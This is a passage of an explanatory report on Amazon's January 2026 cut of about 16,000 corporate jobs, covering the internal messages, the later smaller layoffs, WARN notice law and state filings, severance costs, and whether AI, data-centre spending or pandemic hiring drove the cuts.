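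Galetti also wrote that Amazon would "continue hiring and investing in strategic areas", but she did not name any. She expected staff to ask whether this was the start of a "new rhythm" in which Amazon would announce broad reductions every few months, and wrote, "That's not our plan." She added that every team would continue to evaluate its "ownership, speed, and capacity to invent for customers" and make adjustments as appropriate. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026) reported her denial within about half an hour of the first reports that Amazon had confirmed the cuts.

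### What she left out

Galetti did not name any business unit, or any country except the US. Her remark about international timing showed only that some of the cuts were in other countries. An employee in retail or Prime Video who had read the press reports of 22 January would have learned the total from her, but nothing about their own team. She did not use the name Project Dawn or mention AI.

Galetti also didn't mention the email that had reached AWS staff the day before, although many of her readers must have known about it. Amazon may have finished her post before the mistake. The company had at least planned the post by Tuesday, because Aubrey's draft referred people to it, but there was still the night to add an explanation or apology.

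### How the message compares with Aubrey's draft

Aubrey and Galetti both used the phrase "reducing layers, increasing ownership, and removing bureaucracy", and they led into it with similar words. Aubrey wrote of efforts to "strengthen the company", which TechRepublic's *Amazon Confirms 16,000 Layoffs Following Accidental Email* also quotes, and Galetti wrote of working "to strengthen our organization".

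Galetti introduced her version with "As I shared in October", which suggests that the reasoning, and perhaps some of the wording, was already three months old. Whoever drafted Aubrey's email could have taken the phrases from the company's autumn messages without seeing Galetti's text in advance.

The table below compares the two. For the draft, it relies on the passages that news organisations quoted or described.

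| Subject | Aubrey's draft email | Galetti's message |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Her own organisation within AWS | All Amazon staff |
| How long the work had gone on | "More than a year" | Refers back to October |
| Number of jobs | None given | About 16,000 |
| Countries | US, Canada and Costa Rica | Only the US, when describing the 90 days |
| Individual notices | "Have now been completed" | Not mentioned |
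| Terms for those leaving | None quoted | 90 days, then severance and other support |
| Future cuts | None quoted | Broad reductions every few months "not our plan" |

Galetti's message added the total, the terms and the statement about the future to what AWS employees had read in the draft on Tuesday. The draft was more specific only about where Aubrey's colleagues were losing their jobs. Galetti also avoided the draft's most awkward claim, that everyone affected already knew, by writing of "the reductions we are making today".

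### The emails to people losing their jobs

Amazon notified individual employees in separate emails, also signed by Galetti. The emails began arriving on Wednesday morning, US time, according to a Business Insider report summarised in Mediaweek's *Amazon axes 16,000 corporate roles worldwide* (2026). Employees in the US, the UK and India received them.

The emails were blunter than the message to all staff. Oneindia's *Amazon Sends Layoffs Email, 16,000 Jobs Cut Across US, UK And India* quoted the line "Your role is being eliminated" in its headline. Briefly's *Read the email Amazon is sending to laid-off employees* quotes the same words from the notice Amazon used in October. In both notices, Amazon also attributed the decision to "a thorough review". Amazon seems to have reused its October letter with few changes, which would make sense if the two rounds belonged to one plan.

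Recipients entered what Amazon called a non-working period. They would stay on the payroll with full pay and benefits for 90 days, but the company had restricted their building access. Business Insider also reported on an internal question-and-answer document, which gave the same basic terms and said that employees were not expected to do any more work and would receive severance after the 90 days. Counted from 28 January, that period ended on 28 April.

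Galetti's message to all staff described the 90 days as time to look for a new role at Amazon. Under the individual notice, they were also the person's last 90 days of employment unless they found one. The two descriptions are compatible, but someone who read only the public message could have missed that the people affected had stopped work at once.

Mediaweek reports that Amazon also offered affected staff severance, transitional benefits, external help with finding a job, and a year's free access to AWS Skill Builder, Amazon's online training service for cloud computing. It does not give the size of the severance payments. Its summary also suggests that staff in all three countries would get 90 days of pay. That may be wrong, since Galetti had limited the 90 days to most US employees, and the copy of the notice Business Insider obtained may have been the American one.

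Stanciuc (2026), in *Amazon's 57,000 job cuts and the toll on those left*, wrote in July that job searches that once took laid-off staff four months were taking twelve or eighteen. At that pace, the paid period would have covered at most a quarter of a search, and severance or savings would have had to cover the rest.

### Smaller cuts from March to December

Amazon confirmed at least five more rounds of job cuts in 2026 after Galetti's message, all far smaller than January's.

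| Date | Part of Amazon | Reported number of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Robotics | At least 100 |
| 22 July | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Not disclosed |
| 7 October | Stores, which runs the main shopping website | Fewer than 1,000 |
| 28 October | Devices and services | No more than 250 |
| 1 December | Books, Kindle, Amazon Business and human resources | Fewer than 1,000 |

The dates are when Amazon confirmed the cuts. Amazon described the cuts only in phrases such as "a small number of roles", so the numbers come from people who spoke to Reuters anonymously.

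Amazon cut jobs in its robotics unit less than five weeks after Galetti's message. The unit designs robots and other automated equipment, mainly for warehouses. Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon cuts more jobs; this time in robotics unit*, noted that Amazon had stopped developing a robotic arm called Blue Jay in January, three months after demonstrating it. He did not report that the cancellation caused the layoffs.

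In July Amazon told Millward that it was removing roles "within parts of our AGI organization", the division that builds its large AI models. The division is named after artificial general intelligence, a theoretical kind of AI that could understand and learn as a human does. The affected teams reportedly worked on customising models and on post-training, which means refining a model after its initial training, according to Free Press Journal's *Amazon Lays Off Employees In AGI Division Even As AI Spending Surges*. As in January, US staff got 90 days of pay and benefits, help with job searches and possible severance.

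The first October cut fell during Prime Big Deal Days, one of Amazon's largest sales. Reuters' *Amazon Makes Fresh Job Cuts, Mainly in Retail Division* (2026) reported that it affected people in the US, India and the UK. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*, named customer service, retail engineering and the team that supports outside merchants selling through Amazon as affected. Reuters first put the size of the cut at "fewer than 1,000", then three weeks later at "about 1,000". The first figure is safer because it came directly from a person familiar with the matter and fits Bishop's "hundreds".

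That later story, republished by Tuoi Tre News as *Amazon cuts more jobs, in devices unit, after flurry of product rollouts* (2026), covered the cut in devices and services, which mostly affected software developers. Cherie Robinson, a human resources executive in the unit, wrote to staff that Amazon had carried out "a thorough review of our structure", much the same phrase as in the two earlier notices. Reuters also reported that Amazon sent the emails and text messages early on Wednesday morning, "as is the company's custom". That adds a little support to the idea that the 5 a.m. calendar entry in January was a reminder to send an email rather than a real meeting.

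The December cut coincided with re:Invent, the annual AWS conference in Las Vegas. Human Resources Director's *Amazon job cuts hit HR, books and Kindle units in latest layoffs* (2026) repeated Reuters' figure of fewer than 1,000. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026), GeekWire reported a few hundred cuts in Stores and in People Experience and Technology, the division Galetti leads. James (2026), in *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again*, reported about 300 in the stores team. These figures are consistent with one another and suggest that the true number was well below 1,000.

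Human Resources Director also reported that the January round included roles in retail, AGI and devices. Those are the units Amazon cut in July and October, so the article may have merged the later layoffs with the January ones.

The table is probably incomplete. In July, The News International's *Amazon lays off employees in artificial general intelligence division* (2026) called the AGI cut the latest in "a series of smaller reductions" since January, but the table lists only one earlier cut in that period, in robotics. Amazon also confirmed the devices cut and the December cut only after Reuters asked about them. A cut of a few dozen jobs could easily have gone unnoticed by the public if nobody had tipped off a reporter.

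### Did "not our plan" hold up?

Galetti's statement has held up as worded. She denied a plan to "announce broad reductions every few months", and by early December Amazon had not announced another company-wide round. If the robotics cut was close to its reported minimum, the four cuts with known sizes totaled fewer than 2,350 jobs, less than 15% of the January round. The AGI cut would add to that total, but it affected only parts of one division.

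Galetti had also allowed for cuts like these when she wrote that every team would keep making adjustments, "just as we always have". There was some truth to this, as Bensinger reported that in the year before March 2026 Amazon had trimmed jobs in devices, books, podcasts and public relations, in addition to the two large rounds. In its statement on the robotics cut, Amazon similarly said that it regularly reviews its organisations.

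But the exception was broad. Bensinger took the January announcement as a hint that layoffs would continue, and in October Reuters described the Stores cut as the latest in "a series of small reductions". The pace then picked up, with three of the five known cuts falling between 7 October and 1 December. Two of them affected the stores business. The December round affected several units at once, which makes it harder to describe as an adjustment by a single team.

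Amazon's explanations had become routine too. In October a spokesperson justified the changes in Stores by saying the new structure would "better enable us to deliver on our priorities". In December Amazon used the same words to explain changes to "parts of our teams, in particular businesses". An employee who had taken "not our plan" to mean that the layoffs were over could reasonably have felt misled, even though Galetti had not said they were over.

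There is little evidence that Amazon was carrying out another large reduction in small pieces to avoid announcing it. Before both large rounds, reporters had heard of a target of about 30,000 jobs. No comparable target appears in the coverage of the later cuts, and the known job losses are too few to suggest one. The former employee who spoke to the BBC in January said staff expected redundancies to continue until the end of May. That expectation was only partly right, since the robotics cut is the only one known from those months.

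For most corporate staff, the greater risk is another large round. Stanciuc, citing CNBC, put Amazon's corporate layoffs since 2022 at more than 57,000, or about 16% of its corporate workforce. Almost all of them came from the 27,000 cuts that began in late 2022 and the 30,000 that began in October 2025. Those two groups of cuts began nearly three years apart, so ten months without a broad round is too short a time to tell whether Amazon has finished.

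## Who lost their jobs, and what notice did the law require?

Amazon did not publish a breakdown of the 16,000 job cuts by business, country or city. Spokesperson Zoë Hoffmann told The Center Square, a news service, "We aren't breaking down by city." Dailyfly ran the story as *Nearly 2,200 Seattle-area jobs included in latest round of Amazon corporate layoffs*. Most of the available detail comes from internal messages that reporters read and from notices Amazon filed with US states.

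### Teams and countries

Business Insider reviewed internal messages about layoffs in retail teams and three parts of AWS: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; Redshift, a service for storing and analysing large amounts of data; and ProServe, a consulting team. Its story, excerpted in Briefly's *An Amazon employee used an AI tool to analyze potential teams affected*, also included a longer list that an employee had made with an AI tool, apparently from Slack conversations. Business Insider warned that the list might contain mistakes, and Amazon did not respond to a request to verify it, so it is weak evidence that any particular team lost people.

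The cuts reached at least the US, the UK and India, and AWS later confirmed that it had notified people in Canada too. No source gives the number of jobs lost in any of these countries.

No source gives a figure for job losses at AWS or in Aubrey's organisation. AWS declined to tell CRN, a trade magazine for technology resellers, how many of its employees had lost their jobs, what roles they held or which parts of the business they worked in. CRN suggested in *AWS Layoffs Hit US And Canada Employees As Amazon Sheds 16,000 Jobs* that many were in technical roles if the AWS cuts resembled Amazon's cuts in Washington state. That is a reasonable guess, but the Washington figures cover all of Amazon, not just AWS.

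### The Washington state filing

The most detailed record is the WARN notice that Amazon filed with Washington's Employment Security Department, which released it on 2 February. It covers 2,198 corporate employees, about 14% of the January round. More than 1,400 of them worked in Seattle, and about 630 worked in Bellevue, a city across the lake, according to Halverson's *Amazon lays off almost 2,200 Seattle-area employees*. The rest worked elsewhere in the state or remotely.

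GeekWire reports that Amazon has more than 50,000 corporate workers in the Seattle region, about one in seven of the old worldwide figure of 350,000. Washington's share of the January cuts was also about one in seven, so Amazon does not seem to have spared its home region or singled it out.

More than half of the Washington cuts were in Amazon's core product and engineering organisations, and software development was the largest category. According to CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington*, hundreds of the jobs were software development engineer roles at grades I, II and III. Amazon also laid off data engineers, security engineers, product managers, research scientists, designers, economists and a few directors, including one of finance and one of software development.

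GeekWire noticed many "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" titles in the software and product teams, and took them as a sign that Amazon was removing layers of oversight, as Galetti had said. The titles support her account for only part of the list, because engineers at the three grades CRN names usually manage nobody, and cutting their jobs does little to remove layers.

Amazon had cut slightly more Washington jobs in October, 2,303, although that round was smaller worldwide. The October cuts also included lawyers, tax staff, advertising sales staff and the gaming division, while the January list has few legal, tax or ad sales jobs. The two rounds total 4,501 Washington jobs, which would be nearly half of the almost 9,800 that Halverson says technology companies had cut in the state since January 2025.

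Amazon was also laying off about 400 people at nearly a dozen sites in Washington because it was closing its Fresh and Go shops. These layoffs are not part of the 2,198.

The corporate employees were due to leave between 28 April and late June. Fewer than 2,198 may eventually have left because of internal transfers.

### Filings in other states

California is the only other state for which corporate layoff figures are readily available. Amazon cut more than 1,000 jobs at 27 offices there, according to Briefly's *Huge Amazon layoff hits 27 California offices*, and software engineers were again heavily affected. Particle News gives 769 jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area and 256 in Southern California, a total of 1,025.

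| Place | Corporate jobs cut in the January round |
|---|---|
| Seattle | More than 1,400 |
| Bellevue | About 630 |
| Elsewhere in Washington, or remote | Fewer than 170 |
| San Francisco | 103 |
| Rest of the Bay Area | 666 |
| Southern California | 256 |
| Total for the two states | 3,223 |

These filings account for about a fifth of the 16,000 cuts. Some of the remaining cuts were in other US states and some were abroad, but the split is unknown. The Virginia notice from the same week does not clarify the split, because it covered only shop workers and their managers. Even a complete set of US filings would omit some job losses, since the law does not require notice for every one.

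### What the federal law requires

The U.S. Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act applies to businesses with at least 100 employees, not counting part-timers. It requires them to give written notice at least 60 days before a plant closing or mass layoff. The notice must go to each affected employee, or to their union if they have one, and to the state and local governments.

Under the Act, a "mass layoff" occurs when at least 500 full-time employees at a single site lose their jobs within 30 days, or when at least 50 do and they make up at least a third of the site's full-time staff. A company could therefore cut thousands of jobs across many offices without having to give notice under the Act, as long as the cuts at each site stayed below these thresholds.

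The Labor Department's regulations, in eCFR's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989), allow the buildings on a campus to count as a single site. If Amazon's Seattle offices qualify, the more than 1,400 job losses there were well over the threshold for notice. The California cuts averaged 38 per office, below the federal minimum of 50, so Amazon may have filed notices for some offices that the federal Act did not cover. California's own notice law may explain those filings.

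The regulations require every notice to be specific. An employee without a union must receive a written notice that gives:

- whether the layoff is permanent or temporary
- the date the layoffs are expected to begin, and the date that employee is expected to leave
- whether the employee has "bumping rights", which let a longer-serving worker take the job of a newer one
- the name and telephone number of a company official to contact.

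An employer may give a 14-day window instead of an exact date. It may deliver the notice by any reasonable method designed to ensure that the employee receives it in time. The regulations date from 1989 and give first-class mail and personal delivery as examples, but their wording seems broad enough to include email.

Workers, their unions and local governments enforce the Act by suing, since the Labor Department cannot enforce it. An employer that gives too little notice owes each worker back pay and benefits for the days of missing notice, up to 60, minus any wages it paid for those days. It can also face a penalty of up to $500 a day for failing to notify the local government. A court cannot use the Act to stop a layoff.

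### Washington's own law

Washington's own notice law took effect on 27 July 2025, so it applied to both the October and January rounds. According to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report ESSB 5525* (2025), the law also requires 60 days' written notice but covers smaller employers, starting at those with 50 full-time employees. Fifty job losses within 30 days count as a mass layoff, whatever share of the staff they represent.

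The bill report does not limit that count to one workplace, but the Washington Employment Security Department's *When Washington's version of the WARN Act applies* refers to 50 or more workers "at a single site of employment". The difference could affect a company with many small offices, but probably not cuts as large as Amazon's in Seattle.

A Washington notice must contain more than a federal one. The employer must say whether the layoff results from moving the work elsewhere or contracting it out, and must give the state the names and addresses of the people affected, which the state leaves out when it publishes the notice. State law also bars employers from including anyone on paid family or medical leave in a mass layoff, with a few exceptions.

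### Could the draft email count as notice?

Aubrey's draft email almost certainly did not count as legal notice under either law. In the passages the press quoted, she did not name anyone who would lose their job, give a separation date or provide a contact. She also wrote to her whole organisation, whereas both laws require notice to the affected employee. The Washington statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 49.45.020 — Notice requirement* (2025), states this requirement in almost exactly those words.

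The false sentence about completed notifications does not appear to have broken either notice law. Both laws penalise employers for laying people off without enough notice, but neither forbids announcing a layoff too early or misdescribing its progress. Still, an AWS employee in Seattle who believed the sentence and had received no notice could have wrongly concluded on Tuesday night that their job was safe.

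### Did the mistake shorten anyone's notice?

There is no sign that the early email put Amazon in breach of the notice requirement. The individual emails went out on 28 January, 90 days before the first separations on 28 April. A 60-day notice could have come as late as 27 February. The Washington filing is dated 30 January. One of the California notices, for 89 jobs in Palo Alto, was filed on 29 January, according to LayoffTracker's *Amazon* (2026).

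In the Washington filing, which Dailyfly quotes, Amazon pointed out that WARN "requires only 60 days' advance notice" and that it was giving at least 90. The extra time left room to correct mistakes, because federal regulations let an employer that gives an early but incomplete notice supply the missing details later, as long as everything arrives at least 60 days before the layoff. So even if someone treated the draft email as a very poor first notice, employees would not have lost any time.

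The regulations treat a worker's last day of employment as the date of the layoff. Amazon told the affected employees to stop working at once but kept them on the payroll, so telling them to stop work was not itself a layoff without notice.

### Why the draft named only three countries

The WARN Act does not cover workplaces outside the US, so Amazon had to follow local rules for staff abroad. A later memo to AWS employees suggests this is why the draft mentioned only the US, Canada and Costa Rica.

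Aubrey signed that memo with Prasad Kalyanaraman, vice president of AWS Infrastructure, and Amazon confirmed to CRN that it was genuine. Its wording is similar enough to the draft's to suggest that one was based on the other. Aubrey and Kalyanaraman wrote that notifications in the US and Canada were complete, and that AWS was "following local processes" in other regions. They said these might include consulting employee representatives and could delay notice to affected staff.

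In the UK, for example, an employer that proposes at least 20 redundancies at one establishment within 90 days must first consult employee representatives. Consultation must begin at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if the employer proposes 100 or more redundancies. It must cover ways of avoiding the dismissals, so the employer cannot properly present them as settled when consultation begins. European Union countries have similar rules. An executive at a company cutting jobs in several countries could therefore say that notifications were "completed" in some while consultation was only starting in others.

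This explanation does not fully fit Mediaweek's report that staff in the UK and India received emails on the same Wednesday as those in the US. The British emails may have opened a consultation instead of giving final notice. India's absence from the draft is harder to explain this way, though there may have been no cuts among Aubrey's staff there.

Costa Rica is also missing from the final memo. Amazon may not have finished notifying people there, or it may have intended the joint memo for a different group of employees.

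### What the severance cost

Amazon reported two severance charges but did not say which round of layoffs either one covered. Its results for the quarter that ended on 30 September 2025 included $1.8 billion in estimated severance costs, "primarily related to planned role eliminations". For the quarter that ended on 31 December, Amazon (2026) reported another $730 million. Each quarter closed about four weeks before Amazon announced a round of layoffs, which suggests that the first charge was for the October round and the second for the January round.

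On that reading, severance averaged about $46,000 per job in January, compared with nearly $130,000 in October. The gap is suspiciously large because Amazon described the support for both rounds in similar terms. A different mix of jobs and countries could explain some of it. More likely, the first charge included some of the January cuts, since Amazon appears to have planned the two rounds together. The two charges total $2.53 billion, or about $84,000 for each of the 30,000 jobs.

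That average is rough too. The December charge may include severance for shop workers, since Amazon also wrote down the value of its physical stores that quarter. It also excludes any severance costs Amazon recorded after December.

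## Did Amazon cut the jobs because of AI?

Amazon has not given AI as a reason for the January cuts. Galetti did not mention it in her message, and it does not appear in the passages the press quoted from Aubrey's draft. Both executives wrote about layers, ownership and bureaucracy.

Many headlines linked the cuts to AI anyway, but they ran together three different claims:

- AI was already doing the work of the people Amazon laid off.
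- Amazon cut staff because it expected AI to make them unnecessary.
- Amazon cut staff to help pay for AI infrastructure, mainly data centres.

There is little evidence that AI had already taken over the work. Expectations about AI and the cost of data centres may both have contributed, although Jassy said the October cuts were not really about AI or money.

### What Amazon said about AI and jobs

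Jassy made his best-known forecast in a memo to staff that Amazon published in June 2025. He wrote that Amazon would need fewer people in some existing jobs and more in other kinds of work. He said the net effect was hard to know, but he expected efficiency gains from AI to reduce the total corporate workforce "in the next few years". He also linked AI to company culture in the memo, calling it "a substantial catalyst" for his plan to run Amazon like the world's largest start-up, with lean teams that move fast.

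When Galetti announced the October round in a post on Amazon's website, she expected staff to ask why a company that was performing well would cut jobs. She replied that AI was letting companies innovate much faster, so Amazon needed to be "organized more leanly". She did not write that AI would do the work of the 14,000 people.

Two days later, on 30 October, Jassy played down even that connection. Asked about headcount on a call with investors, he said the cuts were "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). He attributed them to culture, saying that a company that grows quickly for several years ends up with many more people and layers. Fortune's *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon's 14,000 layoffs weren't about cutting costs* (2025) reports that he added that this can weaken the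 ownership of the people doing the actual work, who should be making most of the quick, reversible decisions.

CRN later reported in *Amazon Layoffs* that Amazon's leaders did not discuss AI's effect on either round of cuts. That is right for January, but in October Galetti gave AI as a reason to be leaner and Jassy denied that it was driving the layoffs.

Jassy repeated his denial on 20 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. CNBC's Becky Quick reminded him that he had said the earlier cuts were not because of AI, and he replied, "Yeah, it wasn't." He still expected Amazon to have fewer people within a few years, according to the transcript in Haute Lifestyle's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy Speaks with CNBC's Becky Quick* (2026). He attributed a lot of that to the company's wish to move quickly. He said AI was not yet affecting jobs "in a significant way" but would eventually reduce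 the number of people needed for coding, customer service, research and analytics.

He also spoke that day to The Information, a technology news site. *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force* (Nickelsburg, 2026) reports that he denied replacing laid-off workers with AI and complained about bureaucracy: "You've got the pre-meeting for the pre-meeting for the meeting."

Both interviews took place eight days before Amazon confirmed the January round, so his denials covered only the cuts already made. They probably express his view of the January cuts too, since Galetti described the two rounds as one piece of work. But GeekWire reported that he did not comment on the new cuts during Amazon's results call on 5 February, his first call with investors after them.

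Amazon said its later cuts were about focus and structure. In July a spokesperson told Millward that the company was cutting jobs in its AGI division because it was "sharpening our focus" in a fast-moving field, and that large AI models remained among its most important work. On the December cuts, KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026) quotes spokesperson Brad Glasser as saying that Amazon had adjusted some teams to move fast. *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Grace L., 2026) presents Amazon as explicitly ruling out AI as the cause of that round. Glasser's quoted statement does not mention AI, so the headline may rest on what Jassy had said a year earlier.

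### Had AI already taken over the work?

Some coverage implied that it did. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amazon cuts about 16,000 corporate jobs in the latest round of layoffs* opened by stating that Amazon had said it planned to use generative AI to replace corporate workers. This goes further than Jassy's memo, in which he predicted a smaller workforce over several years and more hiring for some kinds of work. The rumour that Project Dawn was a programme to replace workers with AI went further still.

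The best evidence that Amazon cut the jobs because of AI is that software developers were the largest group in the Washington state filing, and writing code is one of the things AI does best. But Amazon employs many developers, so they would probably have been a large group in any broad layoff. The filing also does not show whether AI had taken over any of their tasks.

In his April 2026 letter to shareholders, Jassy gave the rebuilding of the engine behind AWS's Bedrock service as an example of what AI could do. He thought the job would normally take about 40 people a year. Six engineers using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding service, did it in 76 days, which is about 1.25 person-years of work instead of 40.

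The comparison is rough, because the 40-person team is an estimate and Jassy described the six engineers as very skilled. Even if he overstated the gain several times over, a company that could repeat it often would still need far fewer engineers for the same work. Amazon cut jobs in Bedrock in January, but that does not show that anyone lost their job because of the project. The six engineers were building something new, not taking over the duties of colleagues who had left.

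Outside specialists also doubted that AI had replaced the laid-off workers. J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told HR Dive's sister publication that the cuts were unrelated to AI replacing employees. Andy Challenger, whose firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks layoffs, told Nickelsburg it was "a lot less clear" whether technology companies were replacing jobs with AI.

Amazon's incentives make its denial somewhat more believable. Ernie Tedeschi, a former White House chief economist, told Axios that companies were under heavy pressure to show investors and boards that they were adopting AI. Two executives at Davos told Reuters, in the story that Virginia Business ran, that companies would use AI as an excuse for cuts they had planned anyway. Amazon sells AI tools, so it could have advertised them by crediting them with the savings. But it was also asking its remaining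 staff to embrace AI, which would have been harder if they thought the same tools had just replaced their colleagues.

### Did Amazon cut jobs because it expected AI to help?

It is more plausible that Amazon cut the jobs because it expected AI to reduce the number of people it needed. Jassy had predicted a smaller corporate workforce seven months before the January cuts, and a company that expects to need fewer people has a reason to start cutting early. By saying "not right now, at least," he also left open the possibility that AI would matter later. Amazon came closest to making the connection itself in Galetti's October post, and her reasoning may have applied to January as well.

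However, Amazon began removing layers before Jassy made his forecast. HR Dive traces the effort to a note he sent employees in September 2024, nine months before the AI memo. That fits Aubrey's statement that the work had gone on for more than a year. AI may have strengthened the case for a reorganisation already under way, or made Jassy willing to cut more, but no public document shows that Amazon calculated how many jobs AI would make unnecessary and based the cuts on that number.

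Some employees thought Amazon was relying on AI to make up for the people it let go. Two senior employees told Nickelsburg that managers now expected staff to use AI to cover the extra work when teams shrank. They spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Nickelsburg also saw screenshots of a dashboard that managers allegedly used to track how often employees used AI tools. Both employees expected their AI use to count in their performance reviews. An Amazon spokesperson said the company does not consider AI usage when evaluating employees but, in the reported reply, did not deny that the dashboard existed.

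If the two employees are right, Amazon cut the jobs first and expected AI to help cover the work afterwards, rather than cutting jobs that AI had already made unnecessary. This is riskier for the remaining employees, who have to do the extra work themselves if the tools fall short. But two people cannot show how common this was at a company with hundreds of thousands of office workers.

Matt McClain, who lost his job in the October round, had joined Amazon in 2020 to help predict how many employees it would need. He told Nickelsburg that there was "a forcing mechanism" in the layoffs, because the company expected people to become more efficient by using AI. He also thought slower growth had reduced the need for staff, especially recruiters.

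### The employees' open letter

Amazon Employees for Climate Justice organised an open letter to Jassy and the S-team calling for "a responsible rollout of AI". According to the group's *AI Open Letter* page, more than 1,000 Amazon employees and more than 4,000 supporters have signed it.

The letter raises concerns about jobs, carbon emissions, surveillance and military uses of AI. The signatories accuse Amazon of forcing them to use AI while "investing in a future where it's easier to discard us". They cite Jassy's memo, in which he forecast that Amazon would employ fewer people and promised that the remaining jobs would be more exciting and fun. They write that they have instead faced higher expected output, shorter deadlines, orders to build wasteful AI tools and little investment in their careers.

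The signers' main complaint about jobs is about what Amazon is preparing to do, which fits the idea that it was cutting in expectation of AI better than the idea that AI had already replaced people. The letter is good evidence that some staff distrusted Jassy's plans, but not of how many. A thousand signatures would be about 0.3% of the corporate workforce at the last public count. Some employees who agreed may have been afraid to sign, and others may have signed mainly because they were concerned about climate change.

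### Did the cuts help pay for data centres?

Amazon's spending on AI was growing quickly. With its February results, it forecast about $200 billion in capital spending (money for long-lasting assets such as buildings and computers) for 2026, up from about $131 billion in 2025, according to Chain Store Age's *Amazon Q4 sales top Street; forecasts $200 billion in 2026 cap expenditures*. Some of the money was for other projects, as Jassy also named robotics and satellites. But he said it would go "predominantly" to AWS, PYMNTS's *Amazon Q4 Results Show Agentic Shopping Push Beyond AI Spending* reported. By April he was telling shareholders that most of it would pay for AI infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy highlights AI growth in annual shareholder letter* (2026).

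Gownder thought this was the real reason for the layoffs. He told HR Dive's sister publication that the decision was financial, and that the job cuts and the closure of the Fresh and Go shops both freed capital for AI infrastructure. Challenger similarly saw "a lot of pressure" on technology companies to make cuts because of what they had invested. Neither man claimed inside knowledge of Amazon's decision. But Galetti had lent their view some support in October by writing that the cuts were partly about "shifting resources" towards the company's "biggest bets". She did not name the bets, though AI was surely one of them.

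The layoffs could have paid for only a small part of the data centres. If each of the 30,000 jobs had cost Amazon $300,000 a year in pay and benefits, which is probably high for a worldwide average, cutting them would save $9 billion a year. That is less than 5% of the planned $200 billion in spending and about 13% of the $69 billion increase. Severance would also use up more than a quarter of the first year's savings.

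A modest contribution may still have been welcome, because the planned increase in capital spending was larger than Amazon's free cash flow for 2024, which the company put at $38.2 billion. Free cash flow is roughly the cash a business has left after running its operations and paying for its long-term assets. Investors were also likely to worry about the plan, because Wall Street had expected about $160 billion, according to CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings*. Jassy had to assure analysts that it was not "some sort of quixotic top-line grab", meaning a pursuit of sales without regard to profit. Eight days earlier, the layoffs had shown them that Amazon was willing to cut costs elsewhere. That may have been part of the reason for the layoffs, though no Amazon executive has said so.

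Jassy's statement that the October cuts were "not really financially driven" is the main evidence on the other side. Amazon's profit had risen nearly 40% to about $21 billion in its most recently reported quarter, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. But a profitable company can still prefer to spend on computers instead of staff. Grace L. notes that Microsoft has openly cited its rising AI investments as one reason for its own job cuts.

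### How much does pandemic hiring explain?

Amazon has also said that it hired too many people during the pandemic, when demand for online shopping soared. Axios puts Amazon's workforce at about 650,000 at the start of 2019 and around 1.6 million after the boom. Most of those people worked in warehouses, so the figures do not show how much Amazon overhired in its offices.

McClain, who had worked on the hiring plans, disagreed slightly with the word "overhired". He told Nickelsburg that Amazon had "hired what we needed at the time" and then needed fewer people when growth slowed.

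This explanation does not make clear why Amazon would still be correcting the same mistake in 2026, after large cuts in 2022 and 2023. Scott Bickley of Info-Tech Research Group told HR Dive that the hiring had also created extra layers of decision-making, and that Amazon was still "trimming and right-sizing". That is reasonable, because removing staff does not automatically remove the layers they worked in.

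Removing layers of management does not explain all the cuts, since many of the engineers laid off in Washington probably managed nobody. Amazon may have had too many engineers for its current plans, expected to need fewer because of AI, or wanted to spend the money on something else. It has not published enough about how it decided which jobs to cut for anyone to tell which of these reasons mattered most.
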